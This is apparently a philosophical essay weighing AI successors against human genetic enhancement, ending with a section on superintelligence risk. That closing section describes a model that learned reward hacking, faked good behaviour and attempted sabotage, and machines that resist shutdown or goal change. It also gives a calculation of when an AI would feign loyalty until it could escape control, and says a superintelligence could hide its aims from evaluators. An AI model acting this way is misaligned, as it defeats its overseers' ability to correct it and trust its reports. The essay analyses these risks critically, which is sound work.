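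The podcaster Daniel Faggella named an interview series "worthy successor." In *Inside the symposium where AI researchers debate creating humanity's 'worthy successor'*, Samuel describes such a successor as an AI so advanced that humanity would willingly cede control to it. Faggella treats worthiness as something people still have to define. On his page for *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, an interview with Sutton, he says his podcast is about what comes after man and how we should define and create a worthy successor.

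A definition would have to settle disagreements. Shiller judges a machine by how good its own life is and Dietrich by how well it treats others, so a blissful machine that ignored an animal in agony would do well by Shiller's standard and badly by Dietrich's. Moravec might accept a machine that failed either standard as an heir if it extended the reach of mind. Sutton offers no fixed test because he doubts that there are universal values we can all agree on, although he wants any change to be voluntary.

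### Whether fear of replacement is a prejudice

Shiller says there is "something selfish" about the fear of smarter machines, and compares attachment to our own species with bias in favour of one's own sex or race. But he conflates that attachment with the fear of being killed. The futurists he criticises worry that such machines would be hard to predict and control, and might end our existence. That fear is no more selfish than any other fear of being killed, and Shiller himself rejects replacement by force. His charge applies only to people who would still oppose being replaced if the machines were safe, the process gentle and the successors' lives wonderful.

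*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) offers a way to check whether such a refusal comes from bias. It defines status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the present state of affairs. It cites a study of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Both groups chose among the same six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with the more reliable supply, 60.2% preferred their current service and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable one. In the other group, 58.3% preferred their current service and 5.8% chose the more reliable one.

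The test applies to any quantity that could go up or down, such as intelligence. If someone thinks raising human intelligence would be bad, we ask whether lowering it would be good. If that would be bad too, they have to explain why the present level is better than the levels around it, which is true of few points on a scale. Bostrom and Ord accept that there are sometimes good explanations, such as that evolution may already have found the best value, or that the change may be too costly or risky. Shiller uses the same reasoning when he argues that we are unlikely to have exactly the right amount of misery.

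The test is much less useful against people who oppose replacement. If the quantity is the number of conscious machines, and that number is now zero, nobody can propose lowering it. If the quantity is intelligence or healthy lifespan, the test supports improving humans, which we could do without replacing them. Bostrom and Ord also note that the verdict is less definite for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain a peak than a narrow one. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than they recognise, and that they missed a way to meet its burden of proof.

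If artificial people had lived good lives on Earth for thousands of years and somebody proposed phasing them out to bring back humans, most of us would probably refuse, even if the humans would be somewhat happier. Refusing replacement in both directions could follow from a consistent principle that those already here have a claim their possible replacements lack, though it may look like status quo bias. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) quotes the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who sees something close to a conceptual connection between valuing a thing and wanting it to last. People who value human friendship and music want them to continue, and would not be indifferent if something equally good replaced them. The carter in Rubin's story felt the same way about his work.

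Other considerations can outweigh this kind of loyalty. It is also a clearer reason to protect existing people than to preserve the species, since a gradual decline in births kills nobody.

The philosopher Bernard Williams defends loyalty to the species itself in *The Human Prejudice*. He begins by denying that the universe has a point of view from which humans could be important or unimportant. Favouring humans need only mean that they are more important to us. Williams would therefore have rejected Sutton's request that Patel set human concerns aside and take "the point of view of the universe".

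Williams also argues that this preference differs from racism. When racists have to justify themselves, they seldom cite skin colour alone. They make false claims about intelligence or character to support a practice they already have. But "it's a human being" seems to work as a reason on its own. If we hear that there are humans in a burning building, we try to rescue them before learning anything else about them. Williams describes the underlying idea as loyalty to, or identity with, one's species. We rarely have to put it into words, because no other species on Earth can argue with us about it.

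Williams then imagines benevolent, far-sighted aliens who conclude that things will never get better in this part of the universe until someone removes humanity. People who accept only principles that any rational being could share might have to agree. If they hesitated, they could not be sure their reluctance was more than self-serving prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left is "Which side are you on?" The philosopher Thomas Metzinger imagines a machine that goes further and diagnoses an "existence bias" in our wish to go on living.

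Williams is also suspicious of the ideal of caring equally about all suffering. He thinks that if we felt every creature's pain as vividly as our own, even for a few seconds, we would annihilate the planet if we could. Abolitionists can answer that there are other ways to end suffering, and that they could work towards ending it without feeling all of it at once. But his worry does apply to anyone who would accept humanity's disappearance in order to end suffering.

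Williams is less convincing when he suggests that critics of human privilege must be relying on a cosmic point of view. *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")*, a philosopher's notes on the essay, points out that a person can judge from a human point of view that humans are not more important than other creatures. Williams also acknowledges that lies and violence often accompany loyalty. He has shown that people can refuse to be replaced without being irrational or thinking humans matter to the cosmos, but not that they must refuse.

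What loyalty permits also depends on whether the machines exist yet. Mistreating existing conscious machines would wrong them, whatever we owe our own species, but declining to build them wrongs no one, because no one exists to be wronged. Shiller would answer that ruining the climate wrongs no particular future person either, and we still condemn it. Those who would rather not build successors have to explain why the two cases differ. Their best explanation is probably that our duty to the future is to make sure the lives in it are good enough.

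### Painless and violent replacement

Nearly everyone agrees that human extinction would be bad if it caused suffering or cut lives short. Torres divides philosophers by what else they believe about extinction. Equivalence theorists think human extinction is exactly as bad as the process of dying out. Further-loss theorists also count what the world would lose once humans were gone, such as future happiness, art or unfinished science. Pro-extinctionists think that being extinct would be better than continuing to exist, though most of them condemn killing people to bring it about.

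Torres applies these views to extinction caused by a superintelligence. What these views imply about replacement also depends on who counts as human. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, for example, use "human" to include any descendants, biological or not, with at least comparable moral status.

| View | Gradual, voluntary replacement | Violent replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Not bad | Very bad, because of the suffering and early deaths |
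| Further-loss, if the successors count as human | Not extinction, and perhaps no further loss | A horrible catastrophe, but not extinction |
| Further-loss, if the successors do not count | Very bad, because of what the world loses | Worse still |
| Pro-extinctionist | Better than humanity continuing, unless the successors bring back the same evils | Very bad while it happens, but better afterwards |

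If a machine killed everyone instantly and painlessly, without warning, equivalence theorists would disagree about whether it was bad. Followers of Epicurus hold that death cannot harm the person who dies, while others think that losing the rest of one's life is a great harm even if it doesn't hurt. Neither view supports Shiller's proposal, which excludes killing people.

Shiller's gentle version may also be harsher than he expects. Torres argues that knowing humanity is ending could cause a despair that other catastrophes do not. David Benatar, a pro-extinctionist philosopher, thinks procreation is wrong, but he fears the last generation's lives could be so miserable that creating some new people might be justified to make the decline more gradual. Shiller relies on artificial offspring to prevent this misery. They might provide care and company, but they would be less comforting to people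 who had never wanted humanity to end.

Many further-loss theorists have little reason to insist on biological humans. Torres cites estimates that the universe could support at least 10⁵⁸ digital people in computer simulations. For someone who wants as many happy lives as possible, most of the future's value would then lie in beings unlike us, and the extinction of *Homo sapiens* might be a small loss as long as those beings existed. Torres suggests that some of these theorists could count as pro-extinctionist if "human" means only our species.

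Pro-extinctionists would not automatically welcome machine successors. Benatar argues against existence because of the pain it involves, so his objection would also apply to machines that could feel pain. Eduard von Hartmann, a nineteenth-century German pessimist, wanted humanity to keep developing science until it found a way to extinguish all life in the universe. He would have had a use for smarter machines only as a means to that goal.

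### Successors without consciousness

Dietrich thinks builders will get consciousness "for free". He argues that humans are intelligent machines made of meat and are conscious, so a machine with human-level intelligence will almost certainly be conscious too. The human case alone does not show this, because consciousness might depend on something about living brains that an intelligent computer lacks. Dietrich himself says we are clueless about the mechanisms that produce consciousness.

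Shiller is more careful. He expects that artificial neurons in the right arrangement could reproduce our behaviour, and says we would then feel considerable pressure to think the machines had experiences like ours, though he grants that this remains open to debate. Behaviour would be especially poor evidence if the machines had learned to talk about feelings from human writing, since they might talk that way whether or not they felt anything.

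If the successors felt nothing, their lives could not be good for them, and humanity would have given up its future for nobody's benefit. Even a voluntary decline would be troubling, because people would have agreed to it under a false belief. Let *c* be the probability that the machines are conscious, *H* the total value of a human future, and *M* the value of a machine future if they are. If unconscious machines have no value, replacement is better in expectation only if

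*cM* > *H*.

If the machines had only a 10% chance of being conscious, their future would have to be more than ten times as valuable as the human one to justify replacing humanity. Shiller might accept that condition, because efficient machines could be happier than humans and far more numerous. But the same reasoning would mean accepting a 90% chance of leaving the world with no human experience and nothing to replace it. It would be safer to wait for better evidence about consciousness, or at least to keep enough humans alive to reverse the decision. Shiller's token communities could serve that purpose if the machines let them grow again.

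A lack of consciousness would not trouble strict negative utilitarians. They would have more reason to worry about conscious successors, which might suffer.

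## The case for changing human biology instead

Pearce worries little about machines suffering, because he doubts that digital computers can feel anything. For the same reason, he does not want them to succeed us. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce (2012) argues that humans can become superintelligent themselves by rewriting their own genes. AI would help, but the beings that eventually surpass us would be our descendants.

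### Genes, drugs and electrodes

In an interview with Raal (2025), *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness*, Pearce named three ways to end suffering. The crudest is to put electrodes in the brain's reward system. Rats that can stimulate themselves this way press the lever until they collapse. A perfect mood drug would be better, but Pearce considers drugs a stopgap. He says existing antidepressants don't work for about half of the people who need them, and that the opioid receptors most involved in pleasure are also those most associated with addiction. He prefers editing genes, so that people start life with a higher baseline mood and nobody has to medicate children from birth.

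Uniform bliss would leave people with no reason to do one thing rather than another, so Pearce wants to keep the differences between better and worse feelings. He suggests that if human experience now runs from −10 to +10, an engineered range might run from +70 to +100. Replacing each value *x* with 85 + 1.5*x* would do this and keep every experience in the same order. People could go on preferring Mozart to Morrissey, as Pearce puts it, and would still feel worse after a failure than after a success.

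This works only if differences in feeling are enough to guide behavior, no matter how good the worst feeling is. Pearce points to hyperthymic people, who are unusually cheerful nearly all the time without being manic. They are evidence that people with a high baseline mood can lead active lives. But they still have some bad feelings, so their example doesn't show whether someone would pull a hand off a hot stove just because +70 is less pleasant than +100.

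The editing would rely on narrow AI, software built for particular tasks. Someone planning a change would simulate and adjust it repeatedly before making it. The enhanced person could then help design better software and better edits. Pearce distinguishes changes to eggs, sperm or embryos, which children inherit, from changes people make to their own bodies. He expects inherited gains to build up over hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, and hopes that self-editing will speed up exponentially. He gives little reason to expect this, and having to wait to see what each edit to a brain gene does would slow progress.

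Pearce also wants to increase human sympathy. He considers using drugs modelled on MDMA (ecstasy) or giving people extra oxytocin, a hormone involved in trust and bonding, but he notes that oxytocin can make people less friendly to outsiders. His long-term hope is to engineer something like mirror-touch synaesthesia, a rare condition in which a person who sees someone else get cut feels pain too. Deliberate cruelty would then hurt the person who committed it, but surgery might also hurt the surgeon, who would need some way to keep operating.

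### Why Pearce doubts that computers can feel

Different groups of neurons respond to the colour, shape and movement of a ball, but a person sees one moving red ball. The binding problem is the question of how this happens. Pearce thinks communication between neurons cannot explain it. He told Raal that 330 million Americans communicate with one another, but hardly anyone thinks the United States has a mind of its own, and he asks why 86 billion communicating neurons should be any different.

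His answer is a conjecture that neurons briefly enter a joint quantum state, and that a unified experience is what this state is like from the inside. Ordinary digital computers depend on keeping their ones and zeros separate, which rules out such joint states. On this view, no program, however complex or fast, could make such a computer a single subject that feels pain.

Pearce admits that most AI researchers would consider this idiosyncratic at best. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated that heat would destroy such states in the brain within about 10⁻¹³ seconds, which most people consider far too short to matter. Pearce replies that experience might consist of a very rapid sequence of them, and he wants physicists to test the idea. His comparison with a nation is weaker than he suggests. Citizens exchange a few slow messages, while neurons are in constant and very fast contact, so the lack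 of a national mind is little evidence about what closer connections could do. And if nobody knows how brains produce unified experience, we should also be unsure whether computers have it.

Pearce concludes that digital machines cannot suffer and that they cannot be superintelligent in the full sense, because they would know nothing of what agony or joy is like. He reserves the term "full-spectrum superintelligence" for a mind that grasps every creature's point of view from the inside, and says such a mind could not wantonly hurt anyone, since it would feel the pain as its own. This makes benevolence part of the definition, so the argument does not show that machines that fail to meet it would be safe. Pearce himself says an unfeeling program might convert the world's matter into bliss or misery without any insight into what it was doing.

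In 2012 Pearce also expected unfeeling AI to be bad at understanding people, and therefore vulnerable to the "low cunning of Machiavellian apes". That expectation has not held up, since language models now discuss people's motives fluently, whether or not they feel anything. If he is right about consciousness, the case for replacing humanity fails, but the case for using machines as helpers gets stronger, because an unfeeling machine could look for a cure for depression without any risk of becoming depressed. He told Raal that if he is wrong, and machines can have minds, it would "profoundly affect" the abolitionist project.

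### Children who cannot feel pain

The biological side of Pearce's programme has better evidence. He mentions the gene SCN9A, which carries the instructions for a channel called Nav1.7. The channel lets sodium into the nerve cells that detect injury, which helps them fire. *An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* (Cox, Reimann and colleagues, 2006) reports that people born without this channel cannot feel pain. The research began with a boy in northern Pakistan who put knives through his arms and walked on burning coals as street theatre. He died around his fourteenth birthday after jumping off a roof.

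The researchers then studied six children from three families in the same region. None had ever felt pain, although all could feel touch, pressure and tickling, and could tell hot from cold. All six had bitten and injured their lips or tongues in early childhood, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. Most had fractures or bone infections that nobody noticed until the child limped or stopped using a limb. Each child had two broken copies of SCN9A. When the team put the mutated genes into cultured cells, the resulting channels carried no current above the background level.

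*Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* (Cox, Sheynin and colleagues, 2010) describes three Bedouin sisters aged 3, 5 and 15 who had lost toes and the tips of their tongues, and had pulled out their own teeth. A British girl in the same study broke a bone in her foot at age four. She showed so little distress that doctors first diagnosed a skin infection, and weeks passed before anyone took an X-ray. According to *A novel SCN9A splicing mutation in a compound heterozygous girl*, such injuries help shorten the lives of children who are insensitive to pain. The 2006 study noted no increase in early deaths in its families, but six children are too few to settle the matter.

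These children support Bostrom's warning that anyone who removes pain must replace it with something else. Their cases also hint that learning might take its place. By the age of five the British girl no longer bit her fingers, because adults had reasoned with her. The older children in Pakistan had learned what ought to hurt, and pretended to be in pain after football tackles. But teaching a child this way is slow, and it does not let her detect a broken foot. Pearce would use versions of SCN9A that raise the pain threshold rather than delete the gene, and eventually a warning system that does not feel bad. Nobody has yet found a person who has such a system or shown how to build one.

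### Low pain and low anxiety in one patient

A Scottish woman, whom the press later identified as Jo Cameron, comes closer to what Pearce has in mind. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) reports that at 66 she needed nothing stronger than paracetamol after a normally painful operation on her thumb. She had often noticed burns only when she smelled her own flesh burning. She was talkative and optimistic, scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident.

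The enzyme FAAH breaks down anandamide, a substance the body makes that acts on the same receptors as cannabis and can dampen pain and anxiety. Cameron had inherited a common variant that weakens the enzyme and a rare deletion of about 8,000 DNA letters in a neighbouring gene, FAAH-OUT. Her blood contained 70% more anandamide than the average of four other people, and about three times as much of two related substances. Her son has the deletion but not the common variant, and is partly insensitive to pain.

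Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, worked out how the deletion acts. When they cut the same stretch of DNA out of one copy of the chromosome in lab-grown human kidney cells, FAAH gene activity fell by about half. The missing stretch normally helps keep FAAH switched on. In skin cells from Cameron, 797 genes were more than twice as active as in cells from four other women, and 348 were less than half as active. Some of those differences may have nothing to do with the deletion, since any two people differ in many genes. But if the deletion caused even a fraction of them, a small edit could have effects that nobody intended.

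Cameron's case is encouraging, but her condition has drawbacks. She has scars on her arms and hands, her hip joint wore out without her noticing, and she often forgets words mid-sentence. The evidence about mood is also weaker than the evidence about pain. The researchers could compare her pain with her son's, but nobody knows how cheerful she would have been with ordinary genes.

The common variant lets researchers study more people. About 26% of copies of the gene carry it, so about 7% of people should have it on both copies. *FAAH rs324420 Polymorphism* describes a study of about 900 women having breast cancer surgery, in which those with two copies of the variant reported less pain from cold. Other studies have linked the variant to lower anxiety. But no known gene controls mood the way SCN9A controls pain. Ordinary differences in mood and in the risk of depression seem to depend on many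 variants, most of them with tiny effects. Pearce's hope that changing a handful of genes could immensely reduce the world's misery is therefore more plausible for physical pain than for despair.

### Drugs that act on the same pathways

Researchers can use drugs to test some of these ideas without making a permanent change, because a patient who dislikes the result can stop taking the drug. Attempts to copy Cameron's condition with drugs have gone badly so far. Companies have developed many that block FAAH, but none has reached the clinic, according to Mikaeili and colleagues. One caused a fatal brain reaction in a trial, and later research traced the reaction to the drug's effects on targets other than FAAH.

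Suzetrigine, which blocks Nav1.8, has done better. Nav1.8 is a close relative of Nav1.7 that injury-sensing nerves also use. Bravo, Ajala and colleagues report in *From ion channel biology to clinical practice* (2026) that the drug is more than 31,000 times as selective for Nav1.8 as for the other channels in the family, so it can quiet those nerves with little effect on the heart and brain. It beat placebo in five of the six trials they reviewed, but they call its benefits modest.

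*Suzetrigine*, a 2025 review, reports results from the two largest trials, which measured pain on a scale from 0 to 10 and added up the relief over 48 hours. Among 1,118 patients who had a tummy tuck, suzetrigine's total exceeded the placebo's by 48.4 (95% confidence interval 33.6 to 63.1). Among 1,073 who had a bunion removed, the difference was 29.3 (14.0 to 44.6). Averaged over 48 hours, the extra relief was about 1 point in the first trial and 0.6 in the second. A common combination of an opioid and paracetamol worked about as well. According to *Clinical Efficacy and Safety Profile of Suzetrigine*, the combination worked better than suzetrigine in one analysis of the bunion trial.

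Even so, suzetrigine gives adults in the United States an alternative to opioids for acute pain, and its maker, Vertex (2026), counted more than 750,000 prescriptions in the third quarter of 2026. Trials for long-lasting nerve pain are under way. But a drug that takes one point off the pain of surgery does far less than the mutations do. The children with broken SCN9A genes have lacked a different channel from the one suzetrigine blocks since before birth. Their bodies' natural opioids may also contribute to their painlessness, according to *Painful and painless mutations of SCN9A and SCN11A voltage-gated sodium channels*.

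### Why evolution has not already done it

If a small genetic change could make people calmer or cleverer without any drawback, it would probably have appeared by chance long ago and spread. In 1996 Yudkowsky stated this as a rule: "Any simple enhancement of the human mind is a net evolutionary disadvantage." He called it Algernon's Law, after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story "Flowers for Algernon" whose surgically enhanced intelligence does not last. He announced the rule together with a practical guide to enhancing intelligence, so he did not mean that people should give up trying.

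Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg turned this idea into a test in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009). Under their "evolutionary optimality challenge", anyone who proposes an enhancement has to explain why we have not already evolved to be that way. They accept three kinds of answer: conditions have changed since our bodies evolved, evolution selected for something other than what we want, or evolution could not have produced the trait.

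There is good reason to suppress pain after an operation, because conditions have changed. An injured hunter-gatherer needed pain to keep a broken leg still, whereas a hospital patient has a plaster cast and a nurse. There is also good reason to suppress long-lasting pain that no longer gives patients useful information. But the Bedouin sisters and the British girl suffered serious injuries despite having modern doctors, so the first sharp pain is still a useful warning.

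Mood fits the second answer better. Pearce argues that lifelong bliss was no harder for genes to produce than discontent, and that natural selection eliminated it because it was bad for reproduction. His argument is compatible with Algernon's Law, because an evolutionary disadvantage need not be a disadvantage to the person. However, some traits helped our ancestors reproduce by keeping them alive. A person with no anxiety might be happier but also more likely to walk into danger.

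How common a variant is gives a rough idea of how harmful it is. Complete insensitivity to pain is extremely rare, as one would expect if it often led to injury or early death. The weak version of FAAH could hardly have become so common if it greatly reduced reproduction. Cameron's deletion is rare, and a search of 5,008 copies of the chromosome found only one similar deletion. It may be rare because it is harmful, or just because it is new.

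The third answer appeals most to Pearce. Evolution works by small steps, so it cannot reach a better design if the steps in between are worse. A designer can make several changes at once. In Pearce's example, scientists gave mice extra copies of a gene for a receptor involved in learning. The mice learned faster but were also more sensitive to pain. He suggests that a person who wanted the same enhancement could add a version of SCN9A that raises the pain threshold, because the two edits might work together even if either alone would do more harm than good.

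But this answer doesn't cover the simple edits people could make soon, which are the ones Algernon's Law applies to. A pleasant signal that protects the body as well as pain does would probably need many coordinated changes. Evolution's failure to produce it would then not be evidence against it, but no one knows how to make it. This gives some support to Shiller's view that new minds will be easier to build than existing ones are to repair.

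### Speed and consent

Parents who use IVF can already use genetic scores to choose among embryos. Pearce told Raal in 2025 that the first American companies were offering to screen embryos for IQ, but that none yet offered to screen for pain threshold or mood. He had expected parents to choose happier children as well as cleverer ones. He calls embryo selection "a painfully slow road to paradise".

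A rough calculation supports him. Suppose a genetic score accounts for 5% of the variation in mood, and parents choose the highest-scoring of ten embryos. The best of ten random draws lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and siblings have about half the genetic variance of the whole population, so the expected gain is

1.54 × √(0.05 / 2) ≈ 0.24 standard deviations.

If every couple did this for four generations, or about a century, average mood would rise by roughly one standard deviation. The share of people as unhappy as today's least happy 16% would fall to about 2%. That would prevent a great deal of misery, but far from all of it.

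Editing embryos could be faster, because it can introduce variants that neither parent has. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first babies from edited embryos. Pearce was delighted and expected a reproductive revolution, but China stopped the work and a court sent He to prison. Editing the body's own cells, which makes changes that patients don't pass on, has advanced much further. According to Vertex, American regulators approved its therapy Casgevy in July 2026 for children as young as two with sickle cell disease or a related blood disorder. Doctors remove blood-forming cells, edit them and return them to the patient, but they can't remove and return the parts of the brain that govern mood.

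Pearce calls timescale the biggest problem with his plans for making people kinder, and he expects political compromises to drag on for centuries. He thinks a hundred-year plan to end suffering is technically conceivable but socially unrealistic. Yudkowsky rejected human enhancement in 1998 because he did not think the world had enough time for it. Pearce can be more patient because he thinks machines without feelings will remain tools. But if machines can plan better than we can without feeling anything, they may transform the world before the second generation of enhanced children grows up.

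An embryo cannot consent to an edit, and its descendants may inherit the result. Pearce replies that ordinary reproduction is also an unpoliced genetic experiment, though he grants that the argument "cuts both ways". Children don't consent to inheriting a strong tendency to depression, either. But ordinary reproduction mostly passes on variants that people have lived with for generations, while a new edit may do harm no one has seen before. The case for editing is therefore strongest when it replaces a harmful variant with one that many healthy people already have.

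Adults who edit their own genes can consent, but they need to know the risks. Pearce is right that good trials would take decades. He also says they may be impossible because everyone is genetically unique, but so are patients in drug trials, and researchers deal with that by assigning enough of them to treatments at random. He expects people to go around the regulators and admits that there will probably be accidents and personal tragedies, which a movement to end suffering has more reason than most to avoid.

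### Wild animals

Pearce hopes that meat grown from cells will put an end to factory farming. Wild animals are harder to help, because nobody can treat them one at a time. His answer is the gene drive, a piece of DNA that copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so that nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit it instead of half. If a fraction *q* of the gene copies in a population carry a perfect drive that does its carriers no harm, the next generation's fraction is

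1 − (1 − *q*)².

Starting from one copy in a thousand, the drive would reach 98% in twelve generations. That might take a few years in mice and about three centuries in elephants.

A mouse that feels no pain has no parent to teach it to avoid injury and no doctor to find its broken leg. Cox and colleagues note that mice without any Nav1.7 die shortly after birth, apparently because they fail to feed. A gene drive that spread this change would kill the animals it was meant to help. A milder version might leave them alive but easier for predators to catch, and the drive could spread it through the whole species before anyone understood the damage.

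Reducing pain would leave hunger, disease and predators in place, and if more animals survived, more might starve. Pearce therefore also wants to manage fertility and diet, across tens of thousands of species on land and in the sea. He told Raal that this would take gene drives and "super-smart AI-powered nanobots". So for most of the creatures he wants to save, changing biology also depends on very capable machines that do what their makers intend.

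## The case for caution: humans may be unable to build such machines safely

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligent machine do what its makers intend. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. The book's title is broader than its thesis, which covers only superintelligence built with something like today's methods and understanding. They want an international treaty to stop anyone from building it.

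### From training to extinction

The book's argument has six steps:

1. Intelligence, which Yudkowsky and Soares describe as the ability to predict events and steer them, gave humans power over other animals. Machines could have far more of it than we do.
2. Engineers grow AI systems and do not design them piece by piece. A training program adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, and nobody can tell from the numbers what the system will aim at.
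3. Rewarding a system for some result does not ensure that it will aim at that result.
4. Few of the aims it might acquire would be best served by keeping humans alive and well.
5. It would pursue its aims by gathering resources and preventing interference, and in a conflict with it humans would lose.
6. Nobody would be left to learn from the mistake and try again.

When Yudkowsky and Soares write that a machine "wants" something, they mean that the machine reliably steers toward it, whether or not it feels anything. They support the claim about training with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and a taste for sweet food helped because sugar supplied energy. Once people were clever enough, they invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraception, which let them satisfy their evolved desires without the results that had made those desires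 useful. An observer of early humans could hardly have predicted this, and developers may be equally unable to predict what a trained machine will pursue once it has many more options.

The analogy with evolution shows only that this can happen. Developers can choose training examples, look for unwanted behaviour and train again, whereas nothing in evolution inspected anyone's motives. Most people also still care about their children, so human motives partly match what selection favoured.

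Research on AI itself provides better evidence. Hubinger (2025) and co-workers at Anthropic and Redwood Research taught a language model ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on some of the tasks Anthropic really uses. It learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, fake good behaviour and attempt sabotage, including in the code for their own paper, though nobody had trained it to do these things. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in chat-style tests but not in longer tasks where it acted on its own. The researchers found ways to prevent the wider misbehaviour, so the experiment is stronger evidence that training has unforeseen effects than that nobody can control them.

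### Intelligence and goals can vary independently

Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. In a simple chess program, for example, one part searches through possible moves and another scores the positions they lead to. If a programmer reverses the sign of every score, the program will search just as thoroughly for a way to lose.

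If the thesis is true, Yudkowsky was wrong as a teenager to trust any sufficiently smart mind to be good. But the thesis concerns what is possible, not how likely bad goals are, and training does not pick goals at random from all possible ones. A language model gets both its abilities and much of its apparent character from human writing, so the two may be linked in practice, as Amodei hopes. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a system can learn to predict what kind people say without becoming kind, just as an actor can learn to imitate drunks without getting drunk. Their argument is a good reason not to infer kindness from a system's kind words, but it does not show that the system lacks kindness.

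A capable system can also be unhelpful for less sinister reasons. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what its user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but a developer that could reliably make a system both capable and helpful would presumably have done so.

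### Why most goals give reason to resist control

Goals that have nothing in common can still call for many of the same actions. Haggstrom attributes this idea, known as instrumental convergence, to early work by Yudkowsky, Steve Omohundro and Bostrom. A machine built to cure depression can't do so after someone switches it off, so staying on serves its goal. So does acquiring money and computing power, and so does preventing anyone from changing the goal, because a machine with a different goal would do less about depression. None of this requires ambition or a fear of death, and the same reasoning would apply to a machine built to make paper.

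Whether resistance is worthwhile for the machine depends on its chances. Let *a* be how much it expects to achieve, by the standard of its own goal, if it goes on obeying people. Let *b* be how much it would achieve if it escaped their control, and suppose a failed attempt achieves nothing. If an attempt succeeds with probability *r*, it is worth making only if

*r* > *a* / *b*.

A machine that expects to achieve half as much under human control as outside it would therefore obey until its chance of escape passed 50%. Until then it might behave just like a loyal machine, so its good record would be poor evidence of what it would do later. If its goals were close to ours, *a* would be nearly as large as *b*, and it would resist only when it was almost certain to succeed, as a superintelligence might be but a weak machine never would.

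The calculation assumes a machine that always seeks more of something and has no scruples about how it gets it. A program that only has to finish a translation by noon gains little from owning a power station. If training had given a machine a firm aversion to deceiving people, that aversion would weigh against gaining resources by deception. The claim about "most goals" is therefore too strong unless it means open-ended goals pursued single-mindedly. Haggstrom, who takes instrumental convergence very seriously, calls it unwarranted and uncharitable of Amodei to describe it as the basis for predicting that AI will "inevitably" destroy humanity.

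### Limited makers

The argument from human limits says that people are not clever or good enough to end suffering, so they should build machines that are. But the same people would be building the machines. Let *h* stand for human ability, *E* for the ability needed to end suffering, and *A* for the ability needed to build a safe superintelligence. Those who want machines as helpers have to believe that

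*A* ≤ *h* < *E*.

Evidence of human stupidity and selfishness supports the second half of this. It also counts against the first half, because a lower *h* is less likely to reach *A*. A writer who stresses human limits to show that we need superintelligence also gives us a reason to doubt that we can build it safely.

This does not prove that we can't build such machines safely. Abilities do not really lie on one scale, and people often build things that outdo them. Programmers who are mediocre at chess have written programs that beat every grandmaster. But those programmers could state the rules of chess exactly, see who had won, and change the program after a loss. Each of these is harder with a machine meant to end suffering.

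The makers of a smarter machine would first have to specify what they want. The New Atlantis' *The Problem with ‘Friendly’ Artificial Intelligence* imagines a child asking a robot babysitter for a bowl of ice cream. The right answer depends on the child's health, diet and mood, what the parents would say, and how much force the robot may use if the child helps himself. The essay concludes that people would have to solve ethics before they could guarantee ethical behaviour, and that few programmers are able to do so. A guarantee is too much to demand, since we leave children with human babysitters who have not solved ethics either. Today's language models also give sensible advice about giving a child ice cream. But a human babysitter has limited power and shares most of our instincts, so her mistakes usually stay small.

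People's moral limits also affect the goals they specify for a machine. A company that gives no weight to the suffering of hens is unlikely to train a machine that does, unless someone forces the company to.

They would also have to check the result. Haggstrom quotes Amodei as saying that everyone in Washington would know if we had a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", but replies that a misaligned superintelligence would probably know enough about its situation to hide its aims, or even its intelligence. Checking work is often easier than doing it, but much less so when the thing being checked can work out what the examiner hopes to see.

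Haste makes the work worse. When Yudkowsky announced in a 2008 post that he was not ready to build an AI, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, replied that a safety researcher without a concrete design to study would probably miss important things. Legg also thought that making an AI safe would take longer than building the first powerful one, so a group that insisted on safety first would probably lose the race. Another reader, Vladimir Nesov, answered that there is no point in finishing sooner unless you know your plan leads somewhere good. Legg's point about concrete designs has held up well, because nearly everything researchers now know about misbehaving AI comes from studying real systems. His point about the race is a reason to fear it, because if safety takes longer than power, a group that races will build a powerful AI before it can make one safe.

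### Aircraft and failures people can survive

Fallible engineers have made flying very safe without understanding everything about it in advance. In 1954, after two Comet airliners broke up in the air within three months, British investigators repeatedly pressurised a fuselage in a tank of water until metal fatigue tore it open, and later designers avoided the fault. People who expect gradual correction to work for AI think engineers can make it safe in the same way, without first understanding everything about minds.

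Engineers can learn this way only if people notice the failure, some survive to investigate it, there is time to ground the other aircraft, and the failed machine has not deliberately distorted the evidence. If engineers need to learn from ten serious failures, and humanity survives each one with probability *s*, it survives all ten with probability *s*¹⁰. For airliners *s* is 1, because even a crash that kills everyone on board does not threaten humanity. If *s* were 99%, humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving all ten failures, and if *s* were 90%, the chance would be about 35%.

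Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to compare superintelligence to a space probe. Engineers can test a probe on the ground for years, but some faults appear only after launch, when nobody can reach it to make repairs. For an AI, the equivalent of launch is the point when it could overpower people if it tried. Every earlier test takes place under different conditions, and the inequality above explains why the machine's behaviour might change at that point. They add that a superintelligence might improve itself too fast for people to react, just as a runaway nuclear reactor can escalate too fast for its operators, and that it might search for weaknesses in its restraints as a hacker would.

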